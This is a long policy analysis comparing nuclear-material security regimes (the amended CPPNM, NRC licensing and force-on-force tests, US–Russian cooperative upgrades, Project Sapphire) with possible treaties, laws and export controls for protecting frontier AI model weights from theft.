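The IAEA plans to hold the second conference on 5–9 April 2027. Neakrase (2025), in *A Roadmap to the 2027 A/CPPNM Review Conference*, sets out the hopes of NTI, the nuclear security non-profit, for the meeting:

- States would describe their progress and problems in voluntary national statements, and could use them to announce new commitments or invite an IPPAS mission.
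- They would discuss how threats have changed since 2022, partly in a session open to non-governmental experts and partly in private.
- They could agree that the text is adequate as it stands. It doesn't specify how a theft happens, so it already covers drones, cyberattacks and compromise by AI.
- They would ask for a third conference, which Neakrase considers the most important outcome.

Computer security will probably come up again. It was a major subject in 2022, according to *Agenda Item 3* (Cairney, 2026), a statement to the IAEA's board on behalf of Australia. In it, Australia urged parties to consider before the conference whether existing measures are adequate.

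Neakrase does not want the review to become a formal assessment of how well each state is complying. This is probably wise, because states that expect to be assessed publicly may stay away or block the next meeting. But without such an assessment, the conference will not establish whether any state's plutonium is secure. Representatives of the parties also meet every year, but they discuss the treaty and share experience rather than assess compliance. The review conference may also fail to reach consensus, as ministers did in 2024 when they could not agree on a declaration at the IAEA's broader nuclear security conference.

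### The twelve principles applied to weights

In the table below, "direct" means that developers and governments could apply the principle to weights with little change. "Altered" means that the principle's content would have to change. "Missing" means that the principle depends on an institution or standard that does not yet exist in the United States, where the leading developers are based.

| Principle | Nuclear material | Model weights | Fit |
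| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Responsibility of the state | Each state is responsible for protection on its territory | The same | Direct |
| B. International transport | The sending state is responsible until it properly hands over | The sending state keeps some responsibility as long as the copy exists | Altered |
| C. Laws and regulations | Licences, inspections and penalties | A licence to hold frontier weights, with inspections and penalties | Missing |
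| D. Competent authority | A regulator with enough power, staff and money, independent of bodies that promote nuclear energy | A similar regulator, independent of bodies that promote AI | Missing |
| E. Licence holders | Operators and shippers carry the prime responsibility | Developers share it with cloud companies that run their models | Altered |
| F. Security culture | Every organisation involved gives security due priority | The same, including for research teams racing to release a model | Direct |
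| G. Threat | Protection follows the state's current evaluation of the threat | The evaluation has to put foreign intelligence services first | Altered |
| H. Graded approach | More dangerous material gets stronger protection | Requires agreed categories of models | Missing |
| I. Defence in depth | An attacker has to overcome several layers | Separate networks, data caps, encryption and vetting | Direct |
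| J. Quality assurance | Operators check that their measures meet the requirements | The same, including checks on chips and software from suppliers | Direct |
| K. Contingency plans | Operators and authorities rehearse their response to theft and sabotage | They rehearse cutting connections, cancelling keys and warning others | Altered |
| L. Confidentiality | States protect details that would help an attacker | The same | Direct |

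Five of the twelve principles carry over directly to AI, but this is weak evidence that the nuclear regime suits it. Layers of defence and a good security culture would also be sensible for a bank or a museum. The principles that have no counterpart in AI matter more, because without a regulator, a licence and agreed categories, nobody can tell a company what it has to do.

The threat principle would apply differently to model weights because the likely thieves are different. The nuclear Convention deals mainly with criminals and terrorists, and its parties have little reason to steal nuclear material from each other. Some of the governments negotiating a treaty on weights would probably be the most capable attackers. The amended Convention also does not cover what a state's armed forces do in their official duties, where other international law governs their conduct. If negotiators copied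 that clause, a military hacking unit that stole a model could fall outside the treaty.

### A copy in a foreign data centre

Under the transport principle, a US supplier that ships plutonium abroad needs assurances about the journey. Guards escort the container, and the receiver signs for it at an agreed place. The receiver then has the plutonium, and the receiving state is responsible for it.

Suppose a US company wants to run its best model in a data centre that a local firm owns in a friendly country. The transfer is easy to protect, because the company encrypts the file, sends it in about half an hour and keeps the key. The danger starts when the local machines have to decrypt the weights to use them, and it lasts as long as the model runs there. Assurances modelled on the Convention's would cover only the transfer. After that, the host country would have only its general duty to protect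 what is on its territory. Assurances for weights should cover the whole time the weights are in the host country.

Responsibility cannot simply change hands either. The company still has its own copies of the model in the United States, and a theft abroad makes the protection of those copies almost worthless. So both governments need to remain responsible, for different things:

- The US government decides which models may go, and sets the conditions. One would be that nobody sends a copy on to a third country without its consent.
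- The company controls the key, and releases it only to chips that are running approved software.
- The host country licenses the local firm, screens its employees, and provides police who will come if there is a break-in.
- If someone steals the weights, the host tells the US government at once. The US government then warns every other country where the model runs, since the same weakness may exist there.

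When the contract ends, the company withdraws the key and the local firm deletes the file. A nuclear fuel supplier could ask for the material back and weigh it, but the company has no comparable way to check the deletion. It has to trust that nobody copied the weights from the machines' memory while they were readable.

The host government might also want the weights for itself. It can order the local firm to let government engineers into the building, so its assurances are reliable only if it intends to keep them. IAEA safeguards are meant to detect a state that diverts its civilian nuclear material, but the Convention has no such checks. Technical protection is therefore especially important abroad, because hardware that keeps the weights encrypted outside the chip protects them from the building's owner as well as from burglars, at least until someone finds a way around it.

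Each new host also adds to the risk for all the others. If eight sites each have an independent 2 percent risk of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 15 percent. If one lax host's risk is 10 percent instead, the total rises to about 22 percent, and the careful hosts can do nothing about it. A state that guards its plutonium badly also endangers its neighbours, but the thieves get only that state's plutonium.

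In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the largest closed models to many countries. In May, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

### What a weights convention could contain

Published proposals supply some of the parts, such as the protective measures in the SL5 draft and the minimum level of protection in *Closing the AI Security Gap*. But Argüello's international rules are mainly about publication, and MIRI's draft treaty is about restraining development, so these proposals do not add up to a convention against theft. The following outline is a hypothetical adaptation of the amended nuclear Convention, and not anyone's published proposal:

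1. **Scope.** The convention covers the weights of models in categories that an annex defines, wherever they are on a party's territory.
2. **Protection at home.** Each party passes a law, appoints a regulator, and requires holders of these weights to stop a specified class of attacker.
3. **Copies abroad.** No party lets a covered model leave its territory without assurances for as long as the copy exists.
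4. **Crimes.** Each party punishes copying covered weights without permission, bribing or threatening people to get them, and knowingly receiving or passing on a stolen copy.
5. **Suspects.** A party that finds a suspect prosecutes or extradites.
6. **Warnings.** A party that learns of a theft tells the others within three days. If it finds a stolen copy, it deletes it after collecting evidence.
7. **Updates.** The parties meet every two years. Changes to the annex take effect automatically unless enough parties object by a deadline.

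A treaty on model weights would differ from the nuclear text mostly because weights can be copied. Ordinary theft laws may not fit a thief who leaves the original in place, so the new text has to make copying the crime. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime already obliges its parties to punish unauthorised access to computers. A new convention would add a duty to protect the weights and make it a crime to knowingly pass on a stolen model. The word "knowingly" matters because, after a leak, thousands of curious people may download the file without knowing where it came from.

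The last article is meant to avoid another wait like the one from 2005 to 2016. Shipping treaties already use such automatic updates for technical rules. Still, negotiating the convention could take years, and the first annex might be out of date by the time it took effect. Governments could start with non-binding recommendations, as they did with nuclear material in the 1970s, and put the most useful ones into a treaty later.

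The clause on military use would be the hardest to write. If negotiators copied the nuclear exclusion, a data centre that ran one copy of a model for an army would fall outside the convention, along with all the commercial models in the same building. They could exempt only the army's copy, but a thief could then steal the same weights from a place where the convention didn't apply. A better exemption might cover only models trained or modified specifically for military use, although governments would be tempted to apply it too broadly.

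Negotiators could also ask states to promise not to steal weights themselves. In a discouraging precedent, the United States and China agreed in 2015 not to hack companies for commercial secrets, and by 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. This promise would be hard to enforce because a government can usually deny a hack, but it would still give victims an agreed rule to cite when they wanted to impose sanctions.

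### Why states might sign, and how much a signature is worth

A convention like this would require governments to pass laws, name contact points and issue warnings, but not to admit foreign inspectors. That is probably why the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have all joined the Amendment to the nuclear convention, even though they disagree about much else to do with nuclear weapons.

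Governments and companies would have even more reason to keep inspectors away from weights than from nuclear material. An expert who visits a plutonium store cannot leave with the plutonium, but one with access to an AI company's systems might be able to copy the weights. Even without touching them, the expert could learn how the company trains its models or where its security is weak. A convention without inspectors would also be easy to join for the many countries that hold no frontier weights. Their membership would be useful because thieves might flee to those countries or rent computers there.

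Without inspectors, a party could read its rivals' laws and still not know whether anyone enforced them. A foreign government that read the US rules for Y-12 before the break-in would not have learned about the broken camera or the ignored alarms.

This matters most when a government wants to base a high-stakes decision on another country's security. For example, it might agree to slow a national AI project if it could be sure that no third country would steal its rival's best model and race ahead. A convention built on self-assessment could not give it that confidence, though it could make thieves easier to prosecute, spread warnings faster, and help security officials argue for bigger budgets.

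States could add voluntary missions on the IPPAS model, with visitors who examine procedures and barriers but not the weights. A government whose companies send models abroad could instead require visits as a condition of exporting any copy, as the US government does with nuclear material. Foreign hosts would have a strong incentive to agree, because they want the models. But these visits would cover only the foreign hosts, and nobody would check the developer's own sites, where the weights are created and where the most people handle them.

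## Making private companies comply

A treaty binds states, but companies hold most of the model weights worth stealing. This is not a serious obstacle to copying the nuclear regime, because companies hold nuclear material too. Two privately owned plants, BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, process enough highly enriched uranium to need Category I protection. They mainly make fuel for the US Navy. Companies also own most American power reactors. INFCIRC/225 gives private operators the same advice as state ones. According to NTI's *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025), its main users are national regulators, which base binding rules for civilian sites on it.

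### From a law to a mock attack

The US government's power over these companies comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which forbids them to hold plutonium or enriched uranium without a licence. In 1974 Congress set up the NRC as a regulator independent of the officials who promoted nuclear power. To get a licence, a company must write a security plan explaining how its barriers, guards and training would defeat the attackers described in the design basis threat. Once the NRC has approved the plan, it can punish the company for not following it.

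Inspectors then check whether the company follows the plan. In 2025 they made 162 security inspections and found 64 failings, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. Of the 61 failings at power plants, 41 concerned cybersecurity, which the NRC has inspected routinely only since 2022. The NRC expects cybersecurity failings to fall as the companies gain experience. An AI regulator should probably also expect its early inspections to find many failings.

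Every three years the NRC stages mock attacks at each site. Its inspectors study the defences and, with help from US special operations troops, write scenarios that target the weak points. A trained team then attacks with simulated weapons, while a separate shift of guards keeps protecting the plant. At the plants in Virginia and Tennessee, the attackers may try to steal uranium. In 2025 companies passed 30 of 33 exercises. One result was marginal, and two were "ineffective", meaning the company failed to show that its defences worked as planned.

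If a company breaks the rules, the NRC can issue a formal notice, impose a fine, or change, suspend or revoke the licence. Losing the licence would close the plant, so the NRC rarely needs to revoke it.

This system connects the law to the guards at each site with no step missing, but some steps are weaker than they look. The NRC gave its lowest significance rating to all eight ineffective exercises between 2018 and 2025. It may have had good reasons, but the details are secret, so outsiders cannot judge.

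The NRC is also inspecting less. The failings it recorded fell by 48 percent from 2024 to 2025, but a government shutdown had stopped routine inspections for six weeks, and since June 2025 inspectors have checked only the minimum number of samples unless a company performs badly. Under a 2024 law and a 2025 presidential order to streamline its work, the NRC is merging 11 security inspection procedures into 4. After 2028 it plans to watch a single exercise that each company runs itself. Guards at Y-12 saw test scenarios in advance even when someone else ran the test, so this change removes some of the system's most useful evidence. The NRC's independence isn't guaranteed either, since President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025.

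Private ownership therefore need not stop a government from imposing security rules. Timing is a bigger problem. Nuclear companies needed a licence before they could start, whereas AI developers already train and sell models without one and would fight a law that made them stop and apply. A developer could also move work abroad more easily than a utility can move a reactor, although its need for chips, electricity and staff limits its choice of countries.

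### Attacks by an enemy state

Nuclear companies have to stop thieves and terrorists, but US rules do not make them prepare for war. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) exempts applicants for a reactor licence from taking measures specifically against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The government adopted the rule because people feared that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida.

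The 1967 rule covers applicants for licences to build and run reactors and certain other facilities, such as plants that reprocess spent fuel. The NRC applies the same exclusion to standard reactor designs in section 52.10 of its regulations, *Attacks and destructive acts*. The section of the same name in its newest licensing rules also mentions companies that already hold a licence. The two uranium plants in Virginia and Tennessee hold a different type of licence, which the 1967 rule doesn't mention.

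In practice they get similar relief from another rule. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) requires power reactors and uranium plants to prepare only for attackers against whom "a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend". Private guards are not allowed to own the heaviest weapons, and the NRC thought it unreasonable to demand a defence that only an army could mount.

Neither rule lets a company ignore an attacker just because a foreign government sent him. The NRC defines the threat by what attackers can do, regardless of their nationality or sponsor. If a foreign intelligence service sends a small armed team to steal uranium, the guards have to stop it as long as its numbers, weapons and tactics fall within the design basis threat. The military is responsible for defending against an attack by bombers. The NRC also expects guards to keep fighting attackers who exceed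 the design basis threat, though with less chance of success.

Many people objected to the limit. The NRC received 919 comments on the 2007 rule, and in about 820 of them people asked for protection against aircraft, such as a shield of steel beams and cables around each plant. The NRC refused. It left stopping aircraft to the military and airport security, and told plant operators to prepare to limit the damage from a crash. Critics suspected that "reasonable" meant "affordable". The NRC replied that the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate, and that it had not done so.

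Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued in court that the rule should not be based on what private guards can do. An appeals court upheld the rule in 2009. Public Citizen still had a point, because attackers remain a threat even if a regulator decides that guards cannot stop them, so the limit is safe only if someone else defends against those attackers.

The US military plausibly protects reactors from foreign armies, because attacking one would start a war with the United States, which the military exists to deter. Model weights are different because the most capable thieves work for governments and can attack from their own offices in peacetime. Those governments can deny involvement, and no military force guards the networks the thieves would use. If a law on weights copied the nuclear limit on what companies must defend against, companies would have to stop criminals, while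 the main threat would be left to the US government, which has no system for stopping it.

But the NRC's reason for the limit applies only partly to weights. The law bars a utility from buying anti-aircraft missiles, and it bars an AI company from hacking its attackers, reading foreign spies' messages or checking its staff against intelligence files. The company may still build an air-gapped network, cap its outgoing data and encrypt its weights as well as any army could.

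### Sharing the job with the government

Companies know their own systems, and the largest can afford strong security, but leaving security entirely to them has two problems. Competition discourages them from spending enough, as Nevo argues, and even a company that wanted to do its utmost would lack most of the information its government has about the attackers.

The government could instead take over the defence, as in Nevo's proposal for government-owned data centres. A 1976 study for Congress considered replacing private guards at US nuclear plants with a federal force. The NRC still opposes the idea, arguing that two groups of employees with different bosses would both be responsible for keeping the reactor safe during an attack. An AI company would have the same problem if government staff controlled the network that its engineers were changing every day. It would also have to give the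 government access to the weights, which some customers, especially foreign ones, would dislike. This approach looks more workable for one especially dangerous model than for a public chatbot.

In most nuclear countries, companies and the government share responsibility for security, but they must still decide who does what. Several commenters on the 2007 rule asked for a clear line between the duties of each. The NRC answered that such a line was neither possible nor desirable, and that the two should plan their response together. Leaving the line unclear is reasonable for an armed attack, which everybody can see, but in a silent theft of weights, each side could assume that the other was watching.

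For model weights, it would be better to divide responsibility between company and government by task, regardless of who the attacker is. The company would be responsible for every lock, log and network connection on its own systems, even against the most capable state. The government would provide what only a government can: warnings from its intelligence services, background checks, realistic test attacks, and sanctions or arrests after an attack. A company that ignored a warning could then not excuse itself because the thief worked for a foreign power.

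### What RAND found in other industries

Other industries also hold things that outsiders want to steal or sabotage. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compares seven sets of US security rules (one of its tables lists eight), covering chemicals, electricity, nuclear power, health records, payment cards and government contractors. It concludes that such rules need four elements, and that companies comply less when one is weak.

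- Leadership and institutional capacity. An industry body ran voluntary standards for the electricity grid, and some companies did not follow them fully. Congress gave it the power to punish in 2005. The office that enforces medical privacy has the power but lacks people: its investigative staff shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose.
- Security requirements. These can prescribe a measure, such as a type of encryption, or an outcome, such as keeping thieves out, and many regimes mix the two. Prescriptions are easy to check but encourage box-ticking. Outcomes leave room for better ideas, but somebody has to judge each company's plan. Both go out of date. The government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in over a decade, and its authority to enforce the chemical rules expired in 2023.
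- Compliance verification. The Department of Defense used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found that companies had not consistently put the required controls in place, including basic ones such as a second proof of identity at login.
- Enforcement. Regulators can fine companies, take away a licence or contract, or publish their failures. They mostly use these powers sparingly and give companies time to fix the problem first.

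The evidence on verification is probably the most useful for AI, since AI companies now mostly describe and assess their own security. The study is less help in choosing a regime. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to determine which rules produce the best security, and they spoke to few current employees of AI companies. Their four options for AI come with ratings, which are informed judgements and not measurements:

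| Option | Who would have to comply | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal agencies as customers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that join a consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
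| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

Under the first option, Congress would turn an existing office in the Department of Commerce into a regulator. Developers would register their models, and the regulator would sort the models by training compute. Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would need an approved security plan, regular audits and test attacks by government hackers. Those trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ would need only baseline measures and a yearly audit. The hypothetical biology model described earlier, at 6 × 10²⁴ operations, would fall in this middle group, although it could eventually help experts develop a pathogen.

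Fines for the worst failures would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion would reach that ceiling, $1 billion, after about 200 days, and might accept the fine to stay ahead. The regulator could also halt training until the company fixed the problem, which is the nearest equivalent to suspending a nuclear licence. A halt would hurt a company racing its competitors much more than a fine.

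Even this option has a limit similar to that of the nuclear regime. Mitch and colleagues suggest standards in line with RAND's SL3 and SL4, although their example of a standard is to keep "sophisticated nation-state actors" away from the weights. Neither level is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the strongest states, so a company could meet every requirement and still have its weights stolen by one of them.

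Rules for selling to federal customers would be easier to introduce, because the White House could start the process with a policy memo. But a developer could avoid them by giving up federal business. Agencies can also already use several frontier models through approved cloud services, so developers don't have to apply the full set of controls to their own development systems, where a thief could find the same weights with less protection. An industry consortium would know the technology best, but it would have to persuade its members to accept strict rules and then be willing to shame them publicly. The payment card industry manages something like this because a shop that can't take cards loses customers, but AI developers face no similar pressure.

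The self-regulation option includes shared intelligence, help with standards, and access to government vetting and test attacks. These would be at least as useful to a company under binding rules, so a government can both help companies and regulate them.

### What the law now demands

In September 2025 California became the first US state to pass a law specifically on the safety of frontier AI (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). The law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*), requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders (Mayer Brown, 2025). "Unreleased" most naturally means that the developer has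 not published the weights, so the term would cover the weights of a model that customers use over the internet.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), the company must follow its own framework and update it at least once a year, or whenever it makes a material change. Fines of up to $1 million per violation give the promise some legal force. But the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company with mediocre security can comply by describing it honestly. The company can also redact details that would help an attacker, and these may be the details a reader needs to judge the rest.

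California also does not require developers to report every theft. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but a theft of weights qualifies only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service secretly copied the weights, the developer would probably not have to report it, at least until somebody used the model to hurt people.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers,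 beginning in 2028. The audit requirement is the most promising of the state provisions, given how badly self-certification worked for defence contractors. How much it helps protect model weights will depend on whether auditors test the security or only read the documents.

European law goes further on paper. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the machines that hold it. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, non-state outside groups, and any others they expect. Frontier developers would find it hard to justify leaving out foreign spies, so the code comes closer than the state laws to requiring a defence against them. But each company still sets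 its own security goal. The code also asks companies to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These laws impose a duty, some reporting and some penalties, as the nuclear chain does, but none requires a licence to hold frontier weights, government approval of a security plan before training starts, or a mock attack. The Financial Times reported that security at OpenAI and Anthropic was at or just below SL3. Under these laws, a company at that level can keep operating while it improves.

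The US federal government relies on pressure. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a secretive review programme for new models that he considers voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse may face export controls or other intervention. He objects that the programme seems to exclude open-weight models, which can also be dangerous. That may be a good objection to a review of how models behave, but it makes sense for a rule against theft to exclude them, because nobody needs to steal published weights. Pressure can work faster than legislation, but a company can't check a secret programme's demands against a published standard, and the next administration may drop them.

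### Permission to send weights abroad

Export control is one of the few areas where the US government has tried to regulate weights directly. A January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It made exceptions for companies from the United States and its close allies, and it did not apply to published weights or to closed models less capable than the best open ones. The Trump administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply.

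A licensing rule like this would not have stopped hackers, since they would not apply for a licence. It would have let the government demand good security before a copy left the country, much as nuclear exporters ask for assurances about physical protection. It could also have made it easier to prosecute an employee who sent weights abroad, because prosecutors would not have had to argue that copying a file counts as theft. But it would not have made the original copies in the United States any more secure.

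China proposed its own controls in October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreigners use the model through a website, app or programming interface. This distinction is sensible for protecting weights, because a customer who sends questions to a server in China does not receive a copy of the model. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

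The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so the controls would mainly affect those whose weights they keep private.

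## Paying to secure another country's stocks

A law that tells owners to guard dangerous material achieves little if they can't pay the guards. After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of the US Congress feared that the Soviet Union was about to lose control of its nuclear weapons. That November, Congress passed an amendment by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. It let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million to help the Soviet Union and its successors transport, store and destroy weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. The Soviet Union broke up the next month, and the emergency measure became Cooperative Threat Reduction, a programme that ran in Russia for about twenty years.

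In the early years, more than half of the money paid for dismantling missiles, bombers and submarines. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* reports that more than 7,500 warheads were deactivated. Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus had given up all their warheads by the end of 1996. But dismantling a warhead leaves uranium or plutonium that somebody has to guard.

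Russia inherited about 603 tonnes of these materials in forms that one or two people could carry away, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Soviet security had relied on watching workers closely and punishing them severely. As that control weakened, wages arrived late and organised crime grew. In July 1994 the US embassy in Moscow reported in a cable that staff at two nuclear weapons laboratories had not been paid for three months (National Security Archive, 2014). Smirnov's thefts at Luch two years earlier had already shown how easily an employee could steal material.

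### From an agreement to a working alarm

The Energy Department ran a separate programme to protect the material itself, called Material Protection, Control and Accounting from 1995. Work at a Russian site went roughly like this:

1. **Agreement.** The two governments settled the legal terms. American national laboratories then signed contracts directly with the site.
2. **Design.** Security experts from the laboratories and the site chose the measures together. They began with the material that was easiest to turn into a bomb, and put barriers and sensors close to it rather than at the outer fence.
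3. **Rapid upgrades.** Within 6 to 12 months, workers bricked up windows, fitted stronger doors and locks, sealed containers and introduced the two-person rule.
4. **Comprehensive upgrades.** Over the next 18 to 24 months, they added motion detectors, cameras, a central alarm station and computerised accounts.
5. **Upkeep.** The United States paid for warranties and training for some years while the site learned to run the system itself.

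At Mayak, a major plutonium producer, the programme laid one-ton interlocking concrete blocks over trenches holding more than 5,000 containers of plutonium. Sensors and cameras would raise the alarm, and the blocks would then delay the thieves.

The systems were deliberately less strict than American ones. In 2001 the Energy Department prioritized stopping a single non-violent employee or a small gang over stopping terrorists with explosives, so that its budget would cover more material. This matched what was known about actual thieves such as Smirnov. But by 2007 the department was considering tougher assumptions about attackers because of terrorist attacks in Russia.

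GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) and the 2001 report give these results:

| Date and area | Buildings with at least rapid upgrades | Fully upgraded buildings | Material in the upgraded buildings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2001, Russia | 115 of 252 | 81 | 192 tonnes |
| September 2006, Russia and other countries | 175 of 210 | 124 | About 300 tonnes |

The Energy Department called a building "secured" once it had the rapid upgrades, and GAO thought the term might mislead people. Even an accurate percentage secured can mislead, because 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium is enough for a bomb but is only about 0.004 percent of Russia's 603 tonnes.

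By September 2006, the department had spent about $1.3 billion on this work, or roughly $110,000 for each 25 kilograms of material in the upgraded buildings. That is cheap, though many of the buildings still needed work. Later totals are harder to compare. The Congressional Research Service's figure of $6.4 billion between 1993 and 2014 includes efforts against smuggling and work in other countries, while GAO's figure of more than $1 billion covers only material security projects in Russia.

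### Half a tonne of uranium in Kazakhstan

Sometimes the United States removed the material instead of paying to protect it. In 1992, Kazakh authorities assessing what the Soviet nuclear programme had left on their territory found highly enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant. The uranium was from an abandoned submarine project. The plant was in a closed city, and even local authorities hadn't known about the uranium, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire*.

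Andy Weber, a diplomat at the US embassy, was the first American official to learn of it. In March 1994 he visited the plant with Elwood Gift, an engineer from Oak Ridge, and they took samples. Tests showed that the uranium was about 90 percent uranium-235.

The Americans had reason to hurry. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reports that the factory also contained crates of beryllium, a metal used in some warheads, addressed to Tehran but never sent. The crates suggest that Iran had dealt with the plant as a buyer, though they don't show that it knew about the uranium.

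A team of 31 Americans worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, from 14 October to 11 November to repack the uranium into 448 containers. On 20 and 21 November, Air Force transport planes flew it to Delaware, refuelling in the air, and trucks took it on to Y-12 in Tennessee. Sources differ on whether there were two or three planes and whether the uranium weighed 581 or about 600 kilograms. PBS Frontline's *Project Sapphire* says it was enough for 25 bombs of the Hiroshima type. That bomb used about 64 kilograms, so nine bombs is a closer estimate, though a more efficient design would need less uranium.

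The United States bought the uranium and diluted it into civilian reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards, according to The Astana Times' *Project Sapphire*. Kazakhstan was a willing partner. In ADST's *Operation Sapphire* (2020), an oral history, the American diplomat Janet Bogue describes the US government as the mission's main obstacle. Kazakh accounts, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* repeats, say President Nursultan Nazarbayev started the project with Russia's full knowledge.

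Kazakhstan was an unusually easy case because it had no use for the uranium, and once the uranium was gone, the plant didn't need new alarms or money to maintain them. The equivalent for model weights is deleting a copy that nobody needs, which costs almost nothing but is harder to confirm than removing uranium.

### Access, liability, taxes and upkeep

Russia kept most of its material, so Americans needed repeated access to its sites, and getting that access was the most persistent problem. In 2001 Russia was keeping them out of 104 buildings that held hundreds of tonnes of material. Two years later, GAO blamed the lack of access for the programme's slow progress and saw little reason to expect a change. In 2007 two important warhead production sites were still closed, and Russia had rejected even proposals for less intrusive visits. The United States therefore spent its money where Russia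 allowed it to, which wasn't always where the most material was.

The US government wanted to visit Russian sites partly to confirm that its equipment was installed and working. At one site in 2001, auditors found an entrance gate open and unattended. Russia wanted to protect military secrets, and its officials reportedly complained that they had no similar access to American sites. Some American analysts thought this complaint had some merit.

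Liability and taxes were also problems. An American contractor could cause an accident at a Russian plutonium plant, and somebody would have to pay for the damage, so the United States insisted on legal protection for its staff and contractors. It also insisted that its aid be exempt from tax. The two countries had an agreement covering both matters from 1992, but GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) reported that some programme money still went on Russian taxes.

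That agreement expired in June 2013. By then Russia could afford to do more of the work itself, and it would not renew the old terms. The two governments moved most of the remaining projects under a multilateral agreement, but the Russian defence ministry dropped out, which ended joint work on warhead storage.

Upkeep was expensive too. In 2001 the Energy Department expected the whole programme to cost about $2.2 billion through 2020, with almost a third going to help Russia operate the systems after installation. Congress wanted Russia to take over completely by January 2013. NNSA (2007), the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, announced that the two sides had agreed in April 2007 on a plan for Russia to preserve the upgrades. But in 2010 GAO thought Russia was unlikely to be ready in time, and Congress extended the deadline to 2018.

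Russia ended nearly all the cooperation in December 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine. Bunn and Kovchegin (2017), in *Nuclear security in Russia*, attribute the decision partly to Russia's older objections to having American experts at sensitive sites and to being treated as a weak state that needed help. The partners had also solved the most significant problems and were struggling to find useful projects that both would accept, according to Kovchegin's *Current Challenges in US-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*. Congress then largely prohibited new spending in Russia, so a Russian change of mind would not have been enough to restart the work.

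The break left some work unfinished. At one site, several kilometres of modern fencing, sensors and guard towers were incomplete. At another, Russia stopped a $1 million project to move the guards' building closer and shorten their response time.

### Whether the upgrades lasted

Before American teams left, they rated 25 Russian sites on seven elements of upkeep, such as training, maintenance and testing. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) compares the last ratings, mostly from 2012 to 2014, with those it had reported in 2010. The number of high ratings had risen, and the number of low ones fallen, by about half. This is probably the best evidence that the upgrades were lasting. But the people who ran the projects gave the ratings, many sites still scored low on some elements, and the teams worried that early equipment was already obsolete. There are also no ratings from after the Americans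 lost access.

The evidence for the next few years is only indirect. Bunn and Kovchegin studied public documents and interviewed experts, and found that Russia was still spending money on security. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, reported upgrading protection at 49 buildings and along 28 kilometres of fence in 2016. Its published contracts suggest that its sites were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on nuclear security. Russian practice was arguably better than American practice in some ways, such as testing security without notice.

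The sites were most vulnerable to insiders. At some, American experts had found window gratings that someone inside could open without setting off an alarm. Russian rules required two people to enter certain areas together, but not to stay in sight of each other once inside. Some officials also doubted the threat. In 2002 the head of security for Russia's nuclear complex said it was "absolutely impossible" for terrorists to make a bomb even if they had the material. The independent experts GAO interviewed for its 2020 report thought Russian sites had probably kept up their defences against outsiders, but were unlikely to be protecting adequately against insiders.

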